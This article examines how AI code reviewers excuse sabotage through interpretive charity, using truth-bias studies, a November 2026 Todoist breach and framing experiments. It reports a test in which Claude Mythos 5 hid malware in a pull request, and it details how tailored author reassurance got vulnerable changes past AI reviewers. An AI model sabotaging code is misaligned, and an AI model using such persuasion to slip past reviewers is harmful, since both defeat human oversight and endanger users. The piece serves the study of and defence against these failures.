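# Interpretive charity in AI reviewers that look for sabotage

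## What a reviewer assumes about the author

Interpretive charity means reading ambiguous work on the assumption that its author was honest and competent. Colleagues read each other's work this way every day. The practice now matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, review a growing share of software before it ships. Most of the problems they find are accidents, such as a forgotten check or the wrong variable. Sabotage, which is harm the author causes on purpose and hides from the reviewer, is rare, and a capable saboteur makes it look like an accident. A reviewer that always assumes good faith will therefore usually be right about the author, but it will miss this kind of sabotage.

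### What the reviewer sees

Programmers who share a codebase propose changes through pull requests, which contain the changed lines of code, a title, a description and the name of the account that sent them. Somebody reviews each pull request before it merges. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry count that puts AI in about one review in seven by late 2025. It also reproduces the set-up used by strapi, an open-source project. When a contributor opens a pull request, a temporary machine starts up, copies the repository and launches Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with instructions from the project's developers. The agent can search the project's files, read the history of earlier changes and search the web. It then posts its comments on the pull request. Its security instructions are to check for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker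 can exploit, whether or not anyone planted them), validate how the code cleans its input and review the login logic, and none of them concerns the author's intentions.

Commercial reviewers work similarly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, verify their findings to filter out false positives, and rank the rest by severity. With the tool, the share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. People still decide whether to merge, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the findings neither approve nor block a change. But an odd line with a plausible innocent explanation looks a lot like a false positive, so an agent that accepts the explanation may filter out the finding before any person sees it.

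GitHub's reviewer, Copilot code review, also gathers context from the whole project. The author's own words can affect what it gathers. GitHub explains that if the description mentions an issue number or an incident ID, the reviewer may fetch the matching record from a connected outside system. GitHub's *New public preview features in Copilot code review* (2025) announced that the review would also draw on results from CodeQL, a scanner for security flaws, and ESLint, a rule-based checker. So the reviewer judges the code alongside a good deal of material about it, much of which was written by the person under review. Such cues influence AI judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on bias in AI judges, cites an earlier study in which judges gave the most credit to text attributed to an expert, less to text attributed to an ordinary person, and the least to text attributed to a language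 model.

### Charity in philosophy and in psychology

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in the late 1950s, and W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson built it into theories of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the problem that Davidson's version addresses. A listener who meets a wholly unknown language cannot work out what the speaker means without knowing what the speaker believes, and cannot learn the beliefs without understanding the words. The listener therefore starts by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, wherever that is plausible, and adjusts from there. The listener can revise any particular guess about the speaker but cannot give up the principle, because interpretation cannot start without it. This charity assumes that the speaker is rational and mostly right, but not that the speaker means well. A line of code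 that makes no sense as honest engineering may make sense as a backdoor, a hidden function that someone planted to gain access or control they should not have. Assuming that the author is rational can then mean assuming that the author is hostile. A charitable code reviewer also assumes good intentions, and a saboteur can exploit that assumption.

The psychological counterpart is communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't even think of doubting. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as typical triggers. Truth bias is a related but separate finding. Even when people are asked to judge whether a statement is honest, and so have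 to consider that it might be a lie, they answer "honest" too often. Levine writes in *When to believe lies* that across hundreds of experiments people were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and that they leaned toward belief even after a warning. Levine first took the bias for lazy thinking but later saw it as useful, since communication could hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time.

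### Do language models believe too readily?

In the first experiments to extend this research to language models, the models were more trusting than people. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements truthful, depending on the prompt, while the models judged 67% to 99% truthful. GPT-4 also showed the default in Levine's stricter sense, because it did not raise the possibility of deception when it wasn't asked about honesty.

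Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, ran a larger test on newer models. They took 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake, and asked eight models whether each writer was lying. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments. One prompt was neutral, one mentioned that the text might be deceptive, and one stated that half of the texts were. An unbiased judge would call about half of the reviews truthful. The table gives the share that each of the six main models called truthful.

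| Model | Neutral prompt | "Might be deceptive" | "Half are deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the genuine reviews across the three prompts and caught only 16% of the fakes. Models that reason step by step (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1) called 59% of the reviews truthful on average, against 71% for the others, though R1 called far more reviews truthful than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. So reasoning helps on average, but not reliably. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models also leaned toward "truthful" under simple prompts. Asking them to reason in steps pushed the smaller ones toward "deceptive", while the larger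 ones leaned toward "truthful" under every prompt and were not notably more accurate.

Some evidence counts against a general truth bias. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies on one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model judged 71.7% of statements truthful when people talked about their feelings toward friends, but it judged more than three-quarters of people interrogated about cheating to be lying. In one study, it correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to the university's account of the work (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). The direction of the bias seems to come from the setting as much as from the model. An interrogation already suggests guilt. If the pattern carries over to code, we should expect AI reviewers to trust a pull request with a tidy description,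 because it looks like routine work.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence from software rather than hotel reviews. The team collected feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and had 14 models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, some of which referred to code that the student's program did not contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid raised the rejection rate for invalid feedback to only 30.9%. Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive the judges, so the result shows a readiness to agree, with or without a trusted author.

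However, a model that readily agrees with others is not necessarily lenient. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) tested 40 open-weight models on Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the "wolves" hidden among them and players accuse one another. Each model rated its suspicion of the accused player on a seven-point scale, then reported how much an accusation had changed it. When the model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was an honest villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was secretly a wolf. Larger models did discount accusations from players they already distrusted, but a model so easily swayed by those it trusts could accept a false alarm as readily as a false reassurance.

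All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and none involved planted code. The results make it reasonable to suspect that AI reviewers are charitable, but only tests on code can show whether they excuse sabotage.

### Why charity is usually right

Nobody seems to have counted how often odd code is deliberate, but it is almost certainly much more often a mistake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one pull request in 10,000 carries sabotage and that 5% of the honest ones contain something that looks wrong. Among 10,000 pull requests, a reviewer would then find about 500 honest oddities and one malicious one. Reading every oddity as a mistake would be right about 99.8% of the time. A reviewer that treated all 501 authors as suspects would annoy developers so much that they would soon switch it off.

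The argument has two weaknesses, though. The first is that Levine's default is to assume people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and software that runs on many machines gives attackers an excellent reason. The second is that the arithmetic doesn't distinguish between kinds of oddity, and a password written into the login code is surely more likely to be malicious than a misspelled variable. Charity can be right about oddities in general and still be quite wrong about the few kinds that give someone access.

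### What happened to human reviewers

In February 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used piece of compression software. The backdoor went out in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and it let anyone with a particular private key run commands on an affected machine through OpenSSH, the standard tools for logging in to a computer remotely. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the flaw in late March, and it received a severity score of 10 out of 10. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe Jia Tan as a trusted maintainer who passed the malicious code off as routine maintenance. A colleague deciding how closely to read those changes would have looked at the name and the description, and both suggested that the changes were honest.

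In the "hypocrite commits" affair, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel project deliberately vulnerable patches that looked like ordinary contributions. Some of these got past the kernel's reviewers, according to Alexopoulos and colleagues. A deliberate flaw and an accidental one can be identical, so a reviewer who sees only the patch may find the bug and still be unable to tell whether it was intentional.

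AI systems can now be saboteurs too. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted a pull request to a real open-source project with malware hidden beside a working bug fix. The maintainer closed the pull request after a bystander read the changes and warned publicly about them.

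### Three ways to miss sabotage

Take an invented pull request with the title "Tidy up export permissions" and the description "Refactoring only, no change in behavior." It contains this function, which decides who may download a company's customer data:

```python
def may_export(user, request):
    if user.role == "admin":
        return True
    if request.headers.get("X-Build-Check") == "7f3a91":
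        return True
    return False
```

The second condition is the anomaly. Anyone who attaches the right value to a request can download the data, administrator or not.

One reviewer misses the second condition, suggests a clearer function name, and recommends merging. This is a failure of perception or skill, unrelated to the reviewer's opinion of the author.

Another reviewer says the header is presumably there for automated build tests, asks for a comment explaining it, and recommends merging. It noticed the anomaly but interpreted it charitably, supplying an innocent reason that nothing in the code supports.

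A more careful reviewer writes that the hard-coded header value bypasses the role check and that the author should remove it. This is a good bug report, and it keeps the vulnerability out of the product. But the reviewer handles the change exactly as it would an honest mistake. It does not point out that the author described the change as having no effect on behavior, or suggest that anyone look at the author's other contributions. If the author is a saboteur, they can try again from an account in good standing. This is another example of the default that Levine describes, since the reviewer never considered the possibility of bad intent.

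These failures need different remedies. A reviewer that fails to notice a problem needs a stronger model, more time or a scanner. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious may help when it excuses what it sees, but not when it cannot read the line correctly. A reviewer that never considers intent may only need to be asked about it. Not noticing and excusing often both end in approval, so you cannot tell them apart by counting approvals.

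### Holding the code fixed

An experiment can help show whether a reviewer excused a problem or never saw it. The code stays the same while the framing changes, meaning the wording around the code that affects how it is presented but not what it does. For example, a reviewer could be given the export function once with the description above and once with no description. If it flags the header only when the description is missing, it can evidently see the problem, and the reassuring description led it to excuse the header. If it fails to flag the header both times, it more likely never saw it. The reviewer's comments help distinguish the two cases, because a reviewer that excuses an anomaly usually has to mention it.

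Alexopoulos and colleagues built their first experiment this way. They gave six models 247 source files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files, each under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. The framings ranged from a firm statement that the code contained a particular vulnerability to a firm statement that it did not.

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so a single changed verdict proves little, and the experimenter has to use many files or many repeats. Harmless code has to go through the same framings too. If a reassuring description reduces warnings on good and bad code alike, the reviewer has become less likely to warn in general, which is a different finding from a loss of the ability to tell them apart. A changed verdict is also not always a mistake, since the author's identity is some evidence and a sensible reviewer may look harder at a stranger's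 work. An unsupported claim that the code is safe is much weaker evidence, because a saboteur can easily make the same claim.

### Measuring a reviewer

The results of such experiments are rates, which a small table of invented counts can define. In this example, a reviewer has reviewed 1,000 pull requests, 20 of which contain sabotage.

| | Sabotaged | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 98 | 113 |
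| Not flagged | 5 | 882 | 887 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of reviewed pull requests that are sabotaged, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of sabotaged pull requests that the reviewer flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pull requests that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Although the reviewer is fairly accurate, only 15 of its 113 flags, about 13%, are correct, because harmless pull requests are so much more common.

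Both rates are necessary because a reviewer that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of these pull requests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise notes that an AI judge that calls every answer correct produces a perfect score however bad the answers are. In the student-program experiment, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and Jain and colleagues note that high overall accuracy hid how rarely their judges rejected invalid feedback.

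The threshold is how much evidence a reviewer needs before it flags something. Suppose the reviewer in the table gives each pull request a suspicion score, and its operators lower the score at which it raises a flag. It might then catch 18 of the 20 sabotaged items, a detection rate of 90%, but also flag 294 of the 980 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 30%. Lowering the threshold makes the reviewer flag more items without improving its ability to tell sabotage from harmless work. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

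Discrimination is how well a reviewer separates harmful from harmless items, whatever its threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented reviewer's AUROC is about 0.87 if its curve is drawn as straight lines from the point where it flags nothing, through its two settings, to the point where it flags everything.

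Real results show why threshold and discrimination have to be measured separately. When Alexopoulos and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini their files with a neutral prompt, it flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files and 96.8% of the repaired ones. It was hardly a charitable reviewer, but it wasn't useful either, because it flagged both kinds of file at nearly the same rate.

In the hotel reviews, mentioning that a text might be deceptive raised o3's detection rate from 59% to 75%, while its false-alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 26%, so it got better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the totals that Barkett and colleagues report imply that the same hint raised detection from 53% to about 80% and false alarms from 14% to about 61%. The model stopped being charitable, and its overall accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%.

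## The Todoist breach of November 2026

On November 22 and 23, 2026, an attacker broke into Todoist, a to-do list app with more than 50 million users, and stole data from about 6% of them. The attacker got to the data by sending pull requests that changed the company's automated processes to expose passwords and keys. Todoist's AI reviewer treated these pull requests as ordinary work. The company's chief executive has since discussed why, so the breach offers some evidence on whether a real reviewer excused sabotage or missed it for another reason.

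### From a stolen login to users' data

The attacker began with a stolen login for Todoist's version-control system, which stores the company's code and records every change to it. The attacker first used the login at 14:04 UTC on Sunday, November 22, according to the timeline in Lazzaroni (2026), *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d’utilisateurs*. Todoist has not established how the attacker got the login, according to its incident report, quoted in SafeinAI's *Todoist says an attacker copied sign-in details from some older accounts* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits* that the company's leading theory, which it has not confirmed, is that someone compromised an employee's device.

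The attacker used that login to change workflow files in three repositories. A workflow file lists commands that a company's servers run automatically, for example to test new code or release it. These commands often need passwords and keys, and the attacker's changes collected some of them. The attacker could also read the app's source code, but Todoist found no changes to it.

At 06:06 UTC on Monday the attacker obtained a credential with administrator rights over the employee sign-in system. The attacker then altered one employee's sign-in settings, entered Todoist's cloud systems through that person's work account, and created new accounts to keep access. From 09:08 the attacker could query the databases and run commands on the live service.

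In the largest theft, between 12:45 and 12:51, the attacker downloaded email addresses, account creation dates and password hashes for about 6% of users, or roughly three million accounts. A password hash is a scrambled version of a password that a service stores instead of the password itself. These hashes used SHA-1, an outdated method that makes weak passwords fairly easy to guess, and belonged to users who had not changed their passwords in more than ten years. Todoist found no sign that the attacker signed in to those accounts. It disabled some passwords and signed the accounts out as a precaution, according to its *known issues* page.

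Smaller groups lost more sensitive material. The attacker took access tokens, which let other software into an account, from about 0.003% of users, or some 1,500 people if Todoist has 50 million users. The attacker also searched the tasks and comments of another 0.001% for login details and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases. Each match could return up to 320 characters of text. Todoist's Outlook add-in exposed email subjects, sender details and the opening of messages for a similar share of users. Nobody downloaded the task database in bulk, as Faisal reported in *Todoist Confirms Data Breach* (2026).

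At 17:01 UTC on Monday, almost 27 hours after the attack began, Todoist's monitoring system flagged an unexpected administrator account. The alarm did not depend on anyone judging the code or its author.

### What the chief executive said

Todoist's incident report did not mention the AI reviewer. Faisal reports that Amir Salihefendić, the company's founder and chief executive, described its part in posts on X on November 28 and 29. He wrote on the first day that the reviewer had treated the malicious pull requests "like completely normal PRs". He thought even a junior developer would have noticed the problem. He added that the reviewer "runs on some of the best models right now", and he believed OpenAI's Astra 6.2 was one of them. In his view, the team "didn't have enough guardrails" telling the reviewer to look for data exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system without permission.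 The team added a check for it at 21:27 Central European Time on November 24, a little over a day after the monitoring alert.

On the second day, Salihefendić said the reviewer was not the root flaw. The attackers had hacked a developer first, so the pull requests came from a trusted account. He also said the improved reviewer now detects exfiltration attempts, but that models will not do this "out of the box".

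Less than three weeks before the attack, a post on Todoist's engineering blog described what is presumably the same reviewer, under the name Doistbot. *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2* (Prasad, 2026) reports that Doistbot runs about 4,500 reviews a month and complements human review. Its first version, from August 2025, received the changed lines of code and a prompt containing the team's conventions, architecture and best practices. The developers called that version an experiment and said they would discard it if it produced more noise than help. The prompt's priorities were sensible for catching honest colleagues' mistakes, but they did not include data theft. The team later rebuilt Doistbot several times, so the first prompt is only weak evidence of what it was looking for in November.

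### Three possible explanations

The reviewer may have been charitable toward a trusted account. Workflow files can handle keys for many legitimate reasons, since releasing an app usually means signing in to an outside service. If a colleague appears to have written the change, it's easy to assume one of those reasons.

However, it isn't clear that the reviewer used the author's name, or even saw it. A system that passes on only the changed lines, as the first Doistbot apparently did, may omit the name. Faisal also writes that the changes went through "without a murmur". If that is literally true, the reviewer posted no excuse, although it could have considered the problem and dismissed it without posting anything.

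The missing instruction is the explanation with more direct support. Salihefendić, whose company runs the reviewer, named it as the problem, and the reviewer detects exfiltration attempts now that the team has added a check. A change that steals a key can follow every naming convention and break none of the app's features, so a reviewer that looks only at such things would not flag it. Still, this explanation is convenient for a company that relies on its AI reviewer, since a prompt is easy to change.

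The repair doesn't rule out charity either. An instruction to look for data theft directs the model's attention, but it also implies that the author might be a thief. We would therefore expect the reviewer to improve whether its old prompt was too narrow or the reviewer had been too trusting.

The third explanation, that the models could not understand the code, seems the least likely. If a junior developer would have seen the problem, the changes can't have been very obscure, and strong models can usually follow what a short workflow file does. The reviewer's later success also suggests that it could understand the code all along, provided the team did not change the models at the same time. But Prasad describes a move to open models and "dynamic routing", which generally means choosing a model for each job, to keep the price down, so a weaker model than Astra may have read the attacker's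 changes.

The evidence suggests that the reviewer did not consider the author's intentions by default, and neither the prompt, which didn't ask about theft, nor the trusted account gave it a reason to. This resembles Levine's truth-default, in which people don't think of doubting until something triggers suspicion. Nothing reported so far shows that the reviewer noticed the theft and explained it away, which would be a different failure.

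Several facts would help to decide the matter, but few of them are public.

| Fact | What it would help to show | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's comments and reasoning on the attacker's pull requests | Whether it noticed the theft and excused it | Only that it treated them as normal |
| The changed lines | How hard the theft was to recognize | Only an outline |
| The full prompt in use on November 22 | Whether it covered security at all | Too few instructions on data theft, according to Salihefendić |
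| The models that read the changes | Whether they were capable enough | A mix, probably including Astra 6.2 |
| The verdict on the same changes from an unknown account | Whether the trusted account mattered | Not reported |
| The old models' verdict with the new check | Whether the prompt alone was at fault | The improved reviewer detects exfiltration attempts, but no test results are public |

If Todoist kept the attacker's pull requests, it could settle much of this by running the old reviewer and the new check on them many times, both under the developer's account and under an unfamiliar one. If the old reviewer flagged the changes only under the unfamiliar account, trust in the developer's account would explain the miss. If it missed them under both accounts but the new check caught them, the account would matter less than the prompt, though the old reviewer might still have been giving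 everyone the benefit of the doubt. If the new check also missed them, the models probably could not read the code well enough.

Todoist would also have to include harmless workflow changes. At 4,500 reviews a month, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pull requests would raise about 45 false alarms a month. Todoist has not published a false-alarm rate for its new check.

Even a correct warning might not have stopped the attack. It is not public whether a person also approved the changes, or whether an objection from the reviewer would have blocked them. Some workflows run as soon as someone opens a pull request, so the attacker could have collected the credentials before any review finished.

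### The Imankulov case

Five months earlier, an AI agent had caught malicious code that a person had excused. Claburn (2026), in *Python dev saved from disaster by intuition...and AI*, describes how a supposed recruiter from a small cryptocurrency startup contacted the Python developer Roman Imankulov through LinkedIn. The recruiter said the company needed a lead engineer and asked him to look into some code that didn't work.

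The request seemed suspicious to Imankulov, who had heard of attacks on developers that start this way. He rented a separate server, copied the repository there, and asked a coding agent to inspect the code without running it. He expected to hear that the code was ugly but safe, but the agent almost immediately told him not to run it because it contained a trap. One file, which looked like part of a test suite, hid a backdoor that would fetch commands from an outside server and run them. Installing the project alone would have triggered it.

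Imankulov had already opened that file himself. It looked to him like "a regular sloppy file written by a sloppy developer", and he thought he wouldn't mind fixing it if the company paid him. This is a clear example of interpretive charity, because he saw that something was wrong with the code and put it down to carelessness, even though he suspected the person who had sent it.

Both AI reviewers used Pi, a program that lets a language model work as a coding agent, and Imankulov's ran on OpenAI's Codex. But Todoist's reviewer was checking routine changes with too little instruction about theft, while Imankulov's was inspecting unfamiliar code for a man who wanted to know whether it was safe to run. That difference fits the view that Todoist's prompt was at fault. It also qualifies Salihefendić's remark about what models do "out of the box", since a general question about safety may be enough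 to prompt a warning.

The apparent authors differed too. Todoist's pull requests came from a colleague's account, while Imankulov's code came from a stranger, although the repository's history credited it to a developer with an established web presence. When Imankulov contacted him, the developer said he had not written the code and that people had impersonated him on GitHub before. If the agent looked at the history, it raised the alarm despite the developer's reputation, so a good reputation is not always enough to make an AI reviewer excuse malicious code. But a stranger's reputation may count for less than a colleague's account.

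The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the code also differed. Imankulov's attacker had split up a server address to hide it, which is suspicious in itself once noticed. The changes at Todoist may have looked much more like normal work. The agent could also search a whole repository, including the setting that would run the hidden code on installation, whereas a reviewer that sees only a few changed lines has less evidence to connect.

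Imankulov's experience also casts some doubt on the claim that a junior developer would have caught the Todoist attack. He was an experienced programmer, wary enough to set up a separate server, and he missed the backdoor when he skimmed the file. A junior developer reviewing a trusted colleague's pull request would have had less reason to be careful. The theft code at Todoist may have been far more obvious than Imankulov's backdoor, but Salihefendić made the comparison with a junior developer after he knew what the code did, and a junior developer reading it on November 22 would not have known.

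## Telling the reviewer that the code is secure

In the Todoist breach, the reviewer gave one verdict on one set of changes, and its reasoning is not public. The first experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues kept the code fixed, varied only the framing, and produced 14,910 verdicts.

### One file, five introductions

The files contained C, PHP or JavaScript code. Each of the 247 vulnerable files had a known flaw of one of four types. Two types let an attacker read or write memory outside the area the program had set aside. The other two let an attacker plant a script in a web page (cross-site scripting) or alter a database query (SQL injection). In the 250 patched files, developers had repaired such a flaw. Each of the six models judged every file once under each of the five framings.

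The models saw each file's contents but not its name, project or history. They had to say whether the file was vulnerable, yes or no, point to the vulnerable line, and explain their answer.

Under the neutral framing, the person asking only requested a review for potential security vulnerabilities. Under the mildly suspicious framing, they said they thought there might be a security issue. Under the firmly suspicious framing, they said the code had a particular type of vulnerability and asked where it was. Under the mildly reassuring framing, they said they believed the code was secure and wanted the model to verify it. Under the firmly reassuring framing, they said the code had passed a review and was free of that type of vulnerability, and that the model only had to confirm this.

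The table compares the neutral framing with the firm reassurance. A model "cleared" a patched file if it answered that the file was not vulnerable.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: reassured | Patched files cleared: neutral | Patched files cleared: reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
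| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged 240 of the 247 vulnerable files under the neutral framing but only nine after the firm reassurance. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The mild reassurance had much less effect. It cut detection by 54 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 for GPT-4o-mini, but by less than two points for each of the other four models.

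The first four models in the table came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to today's reviewers. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 date from late 2025. Opus 4.5, the newest of the six, resisted the reassurance best, but Sonnet 4.5 lost more detections than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer models don't always resist better. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers built on later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They concluded that the wording around a change can still sway AI reviewers, with a large gap between proprietary models and those that anyone can download.

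### Flagging by default

These models flagged most files when nobody gave them a hint, which suggests they are not charitable by default. Under this neutral framing, five of the six flagged between 88% and 97% of the patched files. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most lenient, but it flagged the same share of vulnerable and patched files, 68.4%, so its answers did not help tell them apart.

The question probably explains much of this. Asking for a review for security vulnerabilities raises the possibility that there are some, which in Levine's terms is a trigger for suspicion. Each model also read a whole file rather than just a few changed lines, so it had plenty to criticize. The result is therefore compatible with what happened at Todoist, where the reviewer apparently had too little instruction about theft. The same model could plausibly pass a malicious change during routine review and find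 flaws everywhere when somebody asks about security.

The suspicious framings had little room to raise the number of flags, and for most models they hardly changed it. Oddly, Haiku's detection rate fell from 68.4% to 43.7% when the person asking thought there might be an issue, but rose to 83.4% when the person was sure there was one.

The firm reassurance made every model flag fewer vulnerable files and clear more patched ones, which looks more like a higher threshold for flagging than a weaker ability to tell the two apart. GPT-4o-mini changed the most, from flagging nearly everything to clearing nearly everything.

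I would also hesitate to call this interpretive charity.

The reassurance came from the person giving the instructions, and nothing connected that person with whoever wrote the code. A model that accepts the reassurance may be deferring to its user without having any view of the author. An employee might also skim a file if a manager said it had passed review and only needed confirming.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

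A flag on a vulnerable file counts as a detection even if the model cites the wrong line, so the team checked the models' explanations by hand. Under the neutral framing, between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the correct flags pointed to something other than the known flaw. The share was above half for every model except Opus 4.5.

Detection fell after the firm reassurance, but the share of flags with a correct justification rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates gives a rough breakdown of how many vulnerable files were flagged with a correct justification, flagged without one, or missed.

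| Model and framing | Known flaw named | Something else named | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, neutral | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Opus 4.5, reassured | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.5, neutral | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, reassured | 44% | 31% | 25% |

The firm reassurance denied the type of flaw that the file contained, but neither model named that flaw less often. Both named it about three points more often, which is too small a gain to count as an improvement. The flags that disappeared had been raised for other reasons, so Sonnet's 22-point fall in detection greatly overstates what it lost.

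The older models found fewer real flaws after the firm reassurance. Under the neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini must have named the known flaw in at least 28% of the vulnerable files, because no model had a worse record on justifications than Haiku. After the reassurance, it named the flaw in eight files, or about 3%. Haiku fell from about 20% to at most 8.5%.

In one file, DeepSeek V3 found a cross-site scripting flaw under the neutral framing and missed it after the reassurance. It could evidently recognize the flaw, although with only one answer per framing, some of these reversals will be chance. It is harder to tell whether a reassured model notices a flaw and excuses it or just looks less carefully, because the reported checks cover the reasons for flagging a file but not for clearing one. An earlier version of the paper describes 34 vulnerabilities that every model it covered missed after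 the firm reassurance. Most were subtle errors, such as an off-by-one boundary check, and few were glaring omissions. We would expect a reassurance to matter most for subtle errors, since the code itself leaves room for doubt.

Some of the flags on patched files were also correct. Developers had fixed a particular flaw in each of these files, but the files may well contain others. The team examined 240 flags on patched files, ten for each combination of model and vulnerability type, and found that 181 were false and 59 pointed to genuine defects. Of Opus 4.5's 40 flags, 23 (58%) were genuine, compared with only 18% for the other five models together. In the image library OpenJPEG, for example, Opus 4.5 found a memory error that the project's developers later fixed. The models may have seen some of these later fixes in training, so the genuine flags could partly reflect memorization.

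If the sample is representative, Opus 4.5 raised a flag with no real defect behind it on about 37% of the patched files, rather than the 88% the table suggests, which is still a high rate of false alarms. Some of the patched files it "correctly" cleared after the reassurance may also have contained real defects.

The false flags came mainly from misreading the code. In 40% of them the model overlooked a protection already in the code, and in 39% it was wrong about what the code did. Opus 4.5, for example, reported an overflow in the image program ImageMagick because it got the order of two operations wrong. Making such a reviewer more trusting would hide these errors without helping it read the code better, and making it more suspicious would produce more of them.

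### When the reassurance comes from the author

In the team's second experiment, the reassurance accompanied a pull request, where a saboteur would put it. Each of 33 pull requests reintroduced a known vulnerability into one of 20 real projects. The reviewers were Claude Code, running with each project's own instructions, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. They rejected 29 of the 33 when the accompanying text was bland.

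Crude reassurance did not help the attacker. The reviewers often treated unsupported claims of safety as a warning sign, and in one case Claude Code rejected a change that it had accepted with the bland text. But persistent, tailored reassurance eventually got 32 of the 33 changes accepted. When the team repeated the reviews, Claude Code accepted the same pull requests only 76% of the time and CodeRabbit only 66%.

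These reviewers had rejected nearly all of the same changes when the text was bland, so a lack of skill cannot explain most of the misses. This experiment is much better evidence of interpretive charity than the first, because the text came from the supposed author and the reviewers accepted an innocent account of code they had otherwise recognized as dangerous. But they gave an author little credit for merely vouching for the code, and were much more charitable when the author argued for it well.

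Spinellis (2026), one of the paper's authors, wrote on Mastodon that language models "mirror both our knowledge and biases". The experiments don't test this comparison between models and people, since no human reviewers took part, but the team expects that its pull requests would have made people suspicious.

### Removing the description

An obvious remedy is to hide the author's words from the reviewer. When the team deleted the description, the reviewers rejected 16 of the 32 changes they had accepted. The remedy worked better for Claude Code (12 of 17) than for CodeRabbit (4 of 15). When the team also deleted the code comments and the commit message, a note that the author stores with each change, the reviewers rejected another 12. They had also accepted the remaining four with the bland text, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit's system.

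Removing the description restored about half of the lost detections, and removing all of the author's text restored all of them. The team tried this only on harmful pull requests that had succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how many harmless changes the reviewers would reject if they never saw an explanation.

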